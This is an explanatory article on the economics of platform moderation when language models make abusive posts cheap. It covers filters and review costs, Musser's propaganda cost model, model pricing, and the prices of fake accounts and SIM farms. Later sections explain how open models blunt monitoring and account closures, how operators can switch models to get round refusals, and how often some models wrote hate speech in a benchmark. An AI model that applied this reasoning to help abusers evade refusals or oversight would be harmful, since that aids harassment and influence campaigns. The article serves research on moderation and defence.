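# The economics of platform moderation when subtle abusive content is cheap to generate

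## How platforms moderate posts and how the costs are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps or removes, and what happens to the accounts behind them. Large platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube use both software and paid staff to do this. The industry calls the staff, rules and systems involved "trust and safety". *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that covers child protection, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism, and that depends on charities, police and academics as well as the platforms.

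Moderation is an economic problem because of its volume. A court can spend days on one disputed sentence. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, points out that giving every disputed post the same care would bankrupt everyone, so platforms have to settle hundreds of thousands of such disputes a day on a budget. Until recently, people who wrote abusive posts also had to spend a little time on each new message. Large language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, can now write those messages for them. The models can also read and judge posts, so it is not obvious whether abusers or platforms gain more.

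### One post, step by step

Suppose a user writes in a neighbourhood group that families of a certain religion should have their own hour at the public pool, so that everyone feels comfortable. The tone is friendly and the post contains no insult.

Before the user wrote this post, staff drafted a rule on hateful conduct and engineers built a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Dhamani and Engler describe the usual method in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*. People label posts, often thousands of them, as breaking the rule or not, and the program learns to predict the label. A language model may need only a handful of examples. Either way, the platform pays for this work once per rule, plus upkeep.

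When the post goes up, software screens it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, explains in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* that its systems check posts against the company's rules and that most cases are simple. If moderators have already judged an identical item, duplicate matching applies their decision to the copy. The pool post is new, so it gets a score for how likely it is to break the rule. People at the platform choose the thresholds that turn scores into decisions. In one of Feerst's examples, a model automatically blocks an image when it is more than 95 percent confident, and a person could review the rest. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar split, in which software may remove near-certain violations and staff review doubtful ones. The pool post might score 40 percent, which is too low for software to remove it but high enough to need a closer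 look.

The pool post therefore joins a queue, as it would if a neighbour reported it and the software could not settle the report. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, automation picks reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge and then ranks the cases. Meta ranks them by severity, by how fast a post is spreading, and by how likely it is to break the rules. Using a model's scores to decide what people read first is called triage. The pool post would probably rank low on all three criteria because it threatens nobody, few people have shared it, and the software could not determine whether it breaks the rules. It could wait a long time, and a reviewer might never open it.

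A human reviewer reads the post, perhaps the thread around it, and the rule, and then decides. The reviewer may work for the platform or for an outside contractor, and the decision becomes training data for the software. Increasingly, a language model does this review instead. Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that more advanced systems would take over repetitive reviews and that it would rely less on contractors. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that language models had already replaced half of the company's human review requests. Staff complain that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replies that in its latest tests the systems make 13 percent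 fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all violations can hide a weakness on subtle ones.

The platform can then leave the post up, send a warning, remove the post or suspend the account. Software sends the user a notice with the reason, as the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. The user can appeal, asking the platform to look at the decision again. Meta reserves the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts for people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Users in the EU can also go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up as well as posts it took down, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The families at the pool could complain as easily as the post's author, so either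 decision can lead to further work.

Screening a post costs the platform only the inference cost, which is the price of running a trained model once. Notices cost almost nothing. Human review takes minutes of paid work per post, an appeal can take more, and an outside dispute more still. Fewer posts reach the later stages, but each one costs more. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without a human reviewer, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). People were therefore involved in about six million removals. Reviewers read more posts than that, because a count of removals omits the posts they read and left up, as often happens with subtle ones.

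### Subtle and explicit abuse

Explicit abuse contains something that filters catch easily, such as a slur, a threat, a link to a known scam, or text pasted a thousand times. Subtle abuse harms or manipulates people without containing any of these. The pool post is one example. Another is a campaign in which forty accounts each send a librarian one polite message asking whether she has thought about resigning. A third is a three-star restaurant review that complains mildly of slow service, written by someone who has never eaten there.

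These cases are hard to judge for different reasons. Everyone can see the words in the pool post, but people still disagree about whether they break the rule. Feerst warns against treating this disagreement as a problem of accuracy. Engineers can measure and reduce a model's errors in telling dogs from muffins because people agree on what each picture shows. Feerst expects three well-meaning civic groups to produce four definitions of hate speech, and a better model will not reconcile those definitions.

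People disagree less about the messages to the librarian. Anyone who saw all forty together would call them harassment, but a reviewer who sees only one has no reason to act. Judging the restaurant review depends on whether the writer ever ate there, which can't be determined from the text. In both cases, a platform has to look at other signals, such as the age of the accounts, where their owners log in and whether they act together. Software can check some of these signals. Meta describes a system that stopped an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a human reviewer.

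Some subtle content breaks no rule, and a platform may decide that the pool post is an opinion its author is entitled to. Making the decision costs about the same whether the platform keeps the post or removes it, but a mistaken removal silences someone who did nothing wrong.

### What abusers want and when they stop

How much a higher cost deters abusers depends on what they want. In its *Adversarial Threat Report* for the second half of the year, Meta (2026) treats fraud separately from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is speaking. Harassment by individuals needs a third category.

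People who post for profit stop when a post costs more than it earns. Suppose a fake review costs 20 cents to write and place, and is worth 50 cents to the business that ordered it if it stays up. The seller breaks even when 40 percent of the reviews survive moderation. If the cost falls to 1 cent, a survival rate of 2 percent is enough. These numbers are invented, but in general the break-even survival rate is the cost of a post divided by its value. The trade can be very large. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, along with more than 159 million scam ads, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

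Political influence campaigns don't need revenue. A government or party sets a budget, and the campaign runs until the money is gone or the sponsor finds a better use for it. When posts are cheaper to produce, the same budget buys more of them, or the same number in more languages. Meta describes an Iranian network in which some accounts posed as experts, including political scientists, and others amplified them. Meta removed the network before it had built a real audience, so the sponsor gained little influence from the posts it had paid for.

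A harasser usually spends time and runs some risk of punishment, and may want only to distress the target. Forty messages can be enough, and at 20 cents each they would cost 8 dollars. That price would ruin a seller of fake reviews whose posts rarely survive, but it would hardly trouble someone with a grudge. Effort, boredom or the loss of a valued account is more likely to deter such a person. Kelley and colleagues interviewed 43 specialists in workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, and some worried about this group because a lone person can now do what once took an organised operation. This is informed opinion, and the study did not measure how many such people there are.

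### Marginal cost, average cost and the measures of error

Marginal cost is the cost of one more item, such as one more post written or reviewed. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of items. Suppose a platform spends $300,000 a year on a rule and its classifier, and another $10,000 on computing to check a billion posts. The average cost is about 0.03 cents a post, but checking one more post costs only 0.001 cents. With human review, each additional case costs as much as the first. A reviewer who costs $20 an hour and decides 40 cases an hour costs 50 cents a case.

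Abusers deciding whether to start a campaign have to consider its whole cost, including accounts and equipment. Once they have paid for these, the only cost they need to consider is the marginal cost of sending another post.

How many cases reach reviewers depends on how common abuse is and how well the filter works. The counts below are invented.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
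|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 998,100 | 998,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that break a given rule, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, here 600 of 1,500, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60 percent. The filter wrongly flags fewer than one innocent post in a thousand, yet most of its flags are wrong because innocent posts far outnumber rule-breaking ones. A higher threshold for flagging would usually raise precision and lower recall.

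Meta's *Sharing results* defines prevalence as the percentage of content views that are of violating content. "Exposure" would be a better word, since one widely shared post counts for more than a thousand that nobody opens. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) says the company chose this measure partly because it also captures posts that no one detected or reported.

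Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that in late 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything users posted. The second figure sounds far better mainly because it divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of its past actions, sometimes with two people and a third to break ties. The estimate therefore depends on human judgement, and careful people may disagree about subtle abuse.

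Recall is the hardest to measure, because someone has to look for violations among the posts that nobody flagged. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about ten violations. None of the five metrics in Meta's regular enforcement report is recall. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told Congress in 2021 that AI accounted for more than 95 percent of the hate speech Facebook took down. That figure leaves out the hate speech that stayed up, so it is not recall, although it is easy to mistake for it.

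### The question

At the invented prices above, the million posts in the table cost $10 in computing and $750 in human review, or about $1.27 for each violation found. If users then post 9,000 more abusive posts and the filter catches them at the same rate as the earlier ones, it flags 6,900 posts in all, review costs $3,450, and 4,000 abusive posts get through. If the new posts are subtle and the filter catches only one in five of them, it flags 3,300 in all, review costs $1,650, and 7,600 get through. The platform spends less in the second case, but its users see more abuse. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on people who have no say in the activity that causes it.

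A platform's spending is only part of the cost of cheaply generated abuse. Even when writing posts is nearly free, the abuser still needs accounts and an audience, and risks losing both when the platform acts. The platform still has to pay for filters, reviewers and appeals, though language models may make some of that cheaper too. Abusive posts that the platform leaves up harm the people they target, and its mistakes harm users whose harmless posts it removes.

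## What it costs to write abusive posts with and without language models

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gave the first formal estimate of how much a language model saves a propagandist on text. The one earlier attempt Musser knew of to model such costs dealt mainly with faked video and audio. Musser's cost model covers short social media posts and counts only the cost of writing them.

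When a person writes every post, each one costs w/L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. If a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts an hour, each post costs 50 cents.

### What human writers earn and produce

Propaganda operations keep their finances secret, so Musser relied on press reports about Russian ones. Most of these concern the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that posted about American politics around the 2016 election. Its job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 listed monthly pay. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America*, which drew on leaked emails, gave a budget and a quota for Twitter posts. In 2022 a reporter for *Fontanka*, a St Petersburg news outlet, applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, a similar operation, and got an offer.

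The Russian outlet RBC published an investigation of the agency's US desk in 2017, which Musser did not use. Two summaries of it give different pay. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked "Troll Factory"* (2017) puts the lowest pay at about $960 a month, plus bonuses that depended on how audiences reacted. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) gives $1,400 to $2,100. The table converts all pay to hourly wages by assuming, as Musser does, that staff worked 160 to 240 hours a month.

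| Operation | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, job advertisements, 2014–15 | $2.86–$9.53 |
| Internet Research Agency, estimate from its 2014 budget | $3.62–$5.44 |
| Internet Research Agency, US desk, around 2016 | $4.00–$13.10 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41–$2.78 |

Quotas varied as much as wages. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The Internet Research Agency expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to post only five or six times an hour.

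In Musser's data, a post costs between 6 cents, at $1.41 an hour and 25 posts an hour, and $1.91, at $9.53 an hour and five posts an hour. Musser drew thousands of random values from the ranges for wages and hourly output and got an average of 44 cents a post. Using the top US-desk wage would raise the upper limit to about $2.60.

These averages include copies. Staff at such operations often paste the same text many times, so an original post probably cost more than 44 cents.

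### When a person checks a model's drafts

If a model writes and publishes posts without human help, the only marginal cost is inference. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Musser assumes that a short post takes 40 tokens, which cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents at 2023 prices. He allows up to ten times as much for operators who run a model on their own machines, and uses an average of about 1 cent per post. A human writer costs 44 cents per post, so an operator who spent $600 setting up the model would recover the money after about 1,400 posts.

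In 2023 Musser thought that few operators would publish text nobody had read. The more realistic case was a person who checks each draft before it goes out, which requires two more quantities:

- α (alpha) is how many times faster a person can obtain and check a draft than write a post. Someone who writes L posts an hour can check αL drafts.
- p is the share of drafts that the operator can use, perhaps after a light edit.

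The checker earns w an hour and gets through αL drafts, so the labour for one draft costs w/(αL). Inference adds IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the operator has to pay for 1/p drafts to get one post. The model saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Suppose a post written by a person costs 44 cents, checking a model's draft takes a fifth as long as writing a post, inference costs 1 cent per draft, and three in four drafts are usable. Checking then costs 8.8 cents per draft, or 9.8 cents with inference. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 13 cents per usable post, 70 percent less than a post written by a person.

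The same inequality gives the lowest p at which the model is worth using, which here is 9.8 divided by 44, or about 0.22. The threshold is roughly 1/α because inference is such a small part of the cost. If people check drafts five times as fast as they write them, a model saves money if it gets slightly more than one draft in five right.

Musser had no data on how fast propagandists check drafts (α), so he estimated it from studies of programmers using AI code suggestions. Those studies implied values from about 2 to 10, and Musser sampled the whole range. The average break-even point was 25 percent usable drafts, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent, and almost all of that spread comes from α.

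If 75 percent of a language model's drafts are usable, Musser estimates an average saving of about 67 percent, or $3 million over ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A government could plausibly run a campaign of that size. Musser estimates that Twitter removed more than ten million posts from networks linked to each of Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Even early models exceeded the 25 percent threshold on some tasks. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write articles making the same claims as real propaganda. Musser counted 16 of the 18 articles as arguing the intended point, and a short post is easier to write than an article. Among people who read GPT-3's articles, 43.5 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda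 and 24.4 percent of those who read neither.

Musser acknowledges that the wages and quotas come from a handful of reports, nearly all about Russia. A single value of p cannot describe a model that writes good comments but poor articles. The calculation also does not include improvements in quality, such as fewer of the odd idioms that often expose foreign propagandists. Some organisations may not want the savings, such as a government department whose budget depends on its headcount.

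### Prices at the end of 2026

Model prices have fallen a long way since 2023. OpenAI charged $6 per million output tokens for Luna, its smallest current model, in June 2026, cut the price to $1.20 in July, and released a new version at 50 cents in September (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenAI said in July that a task that cost a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier cost about 6 cents on Luna (The Decoder, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*).

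The table below shows the cost of generating a 40-token post on three models. The last column is more realistic because it adds 500 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of reasoning, though both figures are guesses. Many models produce reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it. The Astra price comes from OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, and the others come from Woolf. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download it.

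| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Post alone | With instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 0.16 cents | 2.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.002 cents | 0.03 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | 0.001 cents | 0.02 cents |

If inference costs 0.03 cents instead of 1 cent, the cost per post in the worked example falls only from 13 cents to 12, because nearly all the money goes to the person reading the drafts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) notes that smaller models can cost up to 30 times less to run than the larger ones they replace, but this also saves the operator little while someone checks every draft.

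Posting drafts without checking them saves far more. An operator who posts every draft but reads only one in twenty pays about half a cent a post. One who reads none pays 0.03 cents, several hundred times less than the 12 cents a checked post costs.

### Whether anyone still has to read the drafts

By 2023, some operators had stopped reading model output closely before posting it. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with Russian ties, published articles that still contained the model's notes about the slant it had been told to adopt. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used those notes to work out when the site had started using AI and which model it had chosen.

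Whether checking drafts is worthwhile depends on how much mistakes like these cost the operator. In the worked example, a person's time to check each draft costs 8.8 cents. Suppose one unread draft in a thousand exposes the operation, and each exposure costs $50 in lost accounts and followers. The expected loss is 5 cents a draft, so checking costs more than it saves. If an exposure costs $500, the expected loss is 50 cents a draft, and checking saves money. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an operator with throwaway accounts would skip the check and one with a carefully built persona would keep it.

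Better models make fewer such mistakes, so operators have less reason to check the output. Models can also take over some of the checker's work. DC Weekly's operators had one score news stories for importance, apparently to help choose which to rewrite. But a fluent post can still look wrong to its audience, and at least one operation evidently thought human judgement was still worth paying for. In 2025, according to Radio Moldova, a Russian-funded network in Moldova trained people to write posts with ChatGPT but told them not to rely on AI too heavily, so that the posts would look "organic".

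Outsiders can rarely tell how many campaigns now run without anyone reading the drafts, so estimates of the cost of a machine-written post in 2026 should range from a few hundredths of a cent to about 12 cents, depending on how much the operator has to lose.

### Monitoring and refusals

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that a worker would lose between half an hour and two hours to each closure, worth $6.84 on average. If 75 percent of drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would need about a 4 percent chance of detecting misuse from each draft to make the operator stop using the model.

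Open models considerably weaken the deterrent effect of monitoring and account closures. An operator who can download a model that is almost as good will switch once closures cost more than the difference in quality, and the hosting company can then no longer see what the operator writes. Musser estimates that if the open model is 90 percent as reliable as the hosted one, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, or under 2.5 cents a post, before the operator switches. Operators have little reason to train a large model from scratch. Musser estimates that a $4.6 million training run saves money over adapting an open model for $600 only in campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

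Refusals raise costs in a different way, by lowering p. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of whether language models will write hate speech. It made 1,836 attempts with each of nine models, including some attempts to get round refusals. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, all from OpenAI, produced no hateful text, whereas GPT-4 had produced 312 hateful samples in the original study. The older GPT-3.5 produced 455, down from 1,079. A small open model from Mistral produced the most, 1,253.

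Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled most of the results. Its labels matched a person's on 88 percent of a sample of 900 texts, and most of its errors were harmless texts labelled hateful, so Mistral's true count may be somewhat lower. Only some of the attempts asked for hostile text, so dividing 1,253 by 1,836 does not give p. Still, the result leaves little doubt that a free model will write hate speech often enough to pass Musser's 25 percent threshold.

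GPT-OSS is also an open model, so a model can be free to download and still refuse. But an operator who meets refusals can switch models. Suppose the best model would give 95 percent usable drafts but refuses, and a willing one gives 70 percent. If people check every draft at 2026 prices, switching raises the cost of a usable post from 9.3 cents to 12.6 cents. Refusals therefore add a small cost for an organised campaign. They probably do more to stop a person acting on impulse, who may not know how to run a model at home.

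Refusals will probably also matter less for subtle abuse than for the hate speech in this test. A model can refuse only requests it detects as abusive, and a request for the restaurant review or the message to the librarian would look harmless.

### Whether cheaper writing raised output

DC Weekly offers the best field evidence because its operators switched to AI during a campaign. Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word from a few highly partisan outlets and replaced the outlets' names with its own. After that date, it used GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

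Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers made a more cautious estimate by using the busier period before that as the baseline. The range of topics also widened. In a survey of 880 American adults, articles about Ukraine from before and after the switch were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. The researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as new staff or a bigger budget.

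The increase is hard to interpret because DC Weekly's operators had been copying articles, which costs almost nothing, so the model did not replace writers at 44 cents a post. The model gave them original wording. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no matches, whereas anyone could trace the old articles to their sources. Before language models, an operator could choose between copies, which duplicate matching can catch, and original text, which took paid labor. A model produces original text for little more than the cost of copying. This changes the economics of moderation even if the number of posts stays the same, because a platform can no longer apply one decision to thousands of identical items.

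Evidence from one site cannot show how common the effect is. The specialists at workshops run by Kelley and colleagues forecast that attacks would outpace existing defences at first and that better defences would follow.

### How much writing mattered in the first place

Sceptics argue that writing was never the main expense, so making it cheaper changes little. Musser's sources partly support this. The Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014, and roughly half of it probably went on salaries. Even if every employee did nothing but write, a 70 percent saving on writing would have cut the total budget by only 35 percent. Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts.

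The agency's results on Twitter suggest the same. BuzzFeed News' *New Data Reveals How Some Of Russia's Online Trolls Went Viral* analysed 3.26 million of its tweets and found that most had little impact. Just 79 retweets put a tweet in the top 1 percent. The most successful account, which posed as a Tennessee Republican group, gained nearly 150,000 followers with a little over 10,000 tweets. At 44 cents each, those tweets cost about $4,400 to write. The agency could have afforded to write tweets for many more accounts like that one, so gaining followers was probably the hard part.

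The organisers of the more recent Moldovan network had ChatGPT but still offered people 3,000 lei (about $170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook before the September 2025 election. BBC journalists identified ninety of the accounts, according to *Paid to post* (2025) by DFRLab, a research group that tracks influence campaigns. If each account had its own paid poster, the ninety together cost about $15,300 a month. The wider operation drew more than 55 million TikTok views between January and September, according to Moldova Live's *BBC Uncovers Russian-Funded Network Paying Moldovans to Spread Disinformation Before Elections*. Since text was almost free, the organisers were presumably paying for local people who would run accounts and pass as ordinary users.

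Even DC Weekly owed its greatest success to a few stories. Its operators invented more than a dozen, including a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that report on social media, including members of the US Congress. The thousands of rewritten articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, also measures a campaign's effect separately from its volume. It counts a post towards the effect only after a simulated member of the public has seen it, and compares the outcome with a run without propagandists.

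The sceptical argument is convincing for organised campaigns that want to persuade many people. It is weaker for harassment, where the audience may be one person who reads every message. At the pace of the Russian quotas, writing forty different messages to a librarian would take between an hour and a half and eight hours, long enough for many people with a grudge to lose interest. A model can write all forty in minutes for about a cent, though the harasser would still need forty accounts to send them from.

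## Accounts and reach: the abuser's remaining costs and attempts to raise them

Most large platforms ask for a phone number before they open an account. The platform texts a code to the number and the new user types it in, a step called SMS verification. It is meant to ensure that each account is tied to a real phone, and so probably to a real person.

A ban takes away the account and usually makes the number useless on that platform, so the abuser has to pay for both again. The account cost of a post is therefore

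price of the account / number of posts it makes before the platform removes it

An account that costs 10 cents and makes 50 posts adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each post. If the platform removes the account after one post, it adds the full 10 cents to the cost of that post.

Abusers' accounts last longer when their posts are subtle. Suppose the platform bans an account the first time its filter catches a post, and the filter catches 60 percent of explicit posts but only 20 percent of subtle ones. The account cost per post is the account's price multiplied by the chance that a post leads to a ban. A 10-cent account therefore lasts for an average of 1.7 explicit posts, at 6 cents each, or five subtle posts, at 2 cents each. The gap is wider if only posts that stay up are counted. If the platform leaves earlier posts up after a ban, each account leaves an average of four subtle posts online,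 at 2.5 cents each, or 0.67 explicit posts, at 15 cents each.

### The price of a fake account

Sellers offer SMS verifications in bulk, using thousands of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that people mostly use disposable phone numbers to get round account checks, and that the number of messages sent to them had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Until recently, nobody tracked the price of this service across platforms and countries. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index now does so daily for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, reports the index's first results.

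The researchers found seventeen sellers and ranked them by web traffic. From the ten busiest, they chose a handful that published their prices and stock and whose verifications were about as good as other sellers'. COTSI's *Methodology* puts the number of sellers in the index at five, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts it at four at any one time, with others in reserve. A script collects the prices, and the index averages them, giving more weight to sellers with more stock. The table shows average prices from July 2024 to July 2025.

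| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | Verifications for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 31 |
| United States | $0.26 | 385 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 1,250 |

Prices also differ by platform. The average price of a verification across all countries was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X, 10 cents for Instagram (which the index lists separately from Meta), and 11 cents for TikTok. The messaging apps cost far more, at 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

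These are asking prices for a code, which does not always produce a working account. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, a 10-cent code costs 48 cents per working account from the first seller and about 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference depends on the type of phone number. Platforms block many virtual numbers, but a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

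The market for fake comments, a different one, allows a rough check on these figures. According to a 2022 study that COTSI cites, €10 bought 200 fake comments, or 5 euro cents each. That price had to cover the text, the account and the seller's profit, so the account cannot have added more than a few cents to each comment.

The next table shows how much the life of an account matters.

| Price of the account | Removed after 1 post | After 10 posts | After 100 posts |
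|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents (Meta average) | 8 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.08 cents |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp average) | $1.02 | 10 cents | 1 cent |
| $4.93 (Japan average) | $4.93 | 49 cents | 5 cents |

An operator who posts drafts unread pays about 0.03 cents per post for the text, so even an 8-cent account that lasts for 100 posts costs more than the text posted from it. An operator who pays someone to check every draft spends about 12 cents per post on the text, and the cheapest accounts add little to that unless the platform removes them almost at once. Language models have therefore made accounts the larger expense mainly for operators who have stopped checking drafts.

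### Where the number has to be local

The Cambridge researchers also looked at verification prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. For Facebook and Instagram, they found no link between prices and elections.

According to the researchers, extra demand in a single country pushes up the price of Telegram and WhatsApp accounts because these accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A message to a voter in Brazil looks odd if it comes from a Russian number, so a campaign has to buy Brazilian ones. On Facebook, most readers won't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia, so buyers can get accounts wherever they are cheapest.

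This is indirect evidence of political campaigns, because the index records prices and stock but not who buys. Fraudsters might be busier before elections, or sellers might raise prices because they expect more demand. The increases are also small in absolute terms. Fifteen percent of WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents, or $150 for a thousand accounts.

A Japanese phone number costs about sixty times as much as a Russian one, but the higher price protects Japanese users only where an account needs a Japanese number to be convincing. The Cambridge team suggests that platforms label each account with its country of origin, as X has begun to do. Labels would make local numbers more valuable on platforms where they now hardly matter. They would protect Japanese users more than British ones, because a British number costs only 10 cents. The researchers also found that many sellers already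 offer ways round the labels.

### The price of an audience

A new account has no followers, so an abuser who wants to persuade many people has to build an audience, which takes time, or buy an account that already has one. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts for sale and found median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of verifying an empty account.

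*Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 4,641 YouTube channels for sale on one marketplace, with 823 million subscribers between them and a combined asking price of $160.4 million. Sellers were asking an average of about $195 per thousand subscribers for these existing audiences, roughly twelve times the $16.52 per thousand that an earlier study found for fake subscribers. Some asking prices were fanciful, since sellers wanted more than $1 million for each of sixteen listings across all platforms on the marketplace. Buyers paid about $730 on average in the marketplace's 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount.

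A ban also costs the owner far more when the account has followers. If the platform removes a $298 account after 50 posts, the owner loses about $6 per post. The owner therefore has a strong reason to avoid slurs and threats and to post material that moderators would probably leave up, so abuse from expensive accounts tends to be subtle.

The cost of reach falls mainly on people who want to influence strangers. Harassers mostly avoid it because they can write to their target directly or reply under a post that the target's friends will read, and an account with no followers is enough for that.

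### SIM rules and the British ban

Governments can make phone numbers harder to get in bulk. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate how much the ID rules add to the price.

Such rules burden everyone who buys a SIM card. Most people would only have to show a document, but someone without photo ID could lose access to a phone, and therefore to every service that sends codes by text. A person who needs to post anonymously, such as a whistleblower, would have to trust the phone company with their real name.

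Britain has targeted the equipment instead. A SIM farm is a device that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn, according to Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*. The devices are cheap, and techUK's *The Crime and Policing Bill Explained* notes that buyers do not need to prove their identity. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the ban on SIM farms was in force by 3 November. Under the proposal in the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*, anyone who owns or supplies a SIM farm without a good reason or proper checks would face an unlimited fine in England and Wales.

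As the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that its work with police had led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The arrests came from a trial in which the company identified suspicious activity and passed the information to police (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*), not from the ban. The suspects had allegedly sent fraudulent texts, so the case provides little evidence about fake accounts, although a National Crime Agency official said that SIM farms let criminals create huge numbers of them.

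The price of a British verification would be a better test. It averaged 10 cents before the ban, and the Cambridge team has proposed using its index to track the law's effects. A few weeks is a short time for this test because sellers had millions of British and American verifications in stock during the study and could sell those first.

In September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. If Britain's ban has the same effect, campaigns that need British WhatsApp numbers will have to pay more, while those on Facebook can use numbers from other countries.

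Technology may also weaken the ban. In January, several members of the House of Lords warned that the bill as drafted covered devices for physical SIM cards but not virtual ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government had planned to let ministers extend the ban to other equipment. *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud* reports that most consultation respondents accepted this if the power had clear limits, though some worried that the definition would cover legitimate uses. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on which uses of such devices remain lawful.

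Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has ordered mobile networks to limit how many messages pay-as-you-go SIM cards can send, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. This should hamper people who send scam texts in bulk, but it will probably do little about fake accounts, because a number used for verification only has to receive a code.

### Why a dearer phone number adds so little

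A seller can use one SIM card to open accounts on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, one of the index's creators, explains that sellers recover the cost of a card from popular platforms such as Facebook and then profit from the rest. If a seller gets 50 verifications from each card, a rule that raises the price of a card by $5 adds only 10 cents to each verification.

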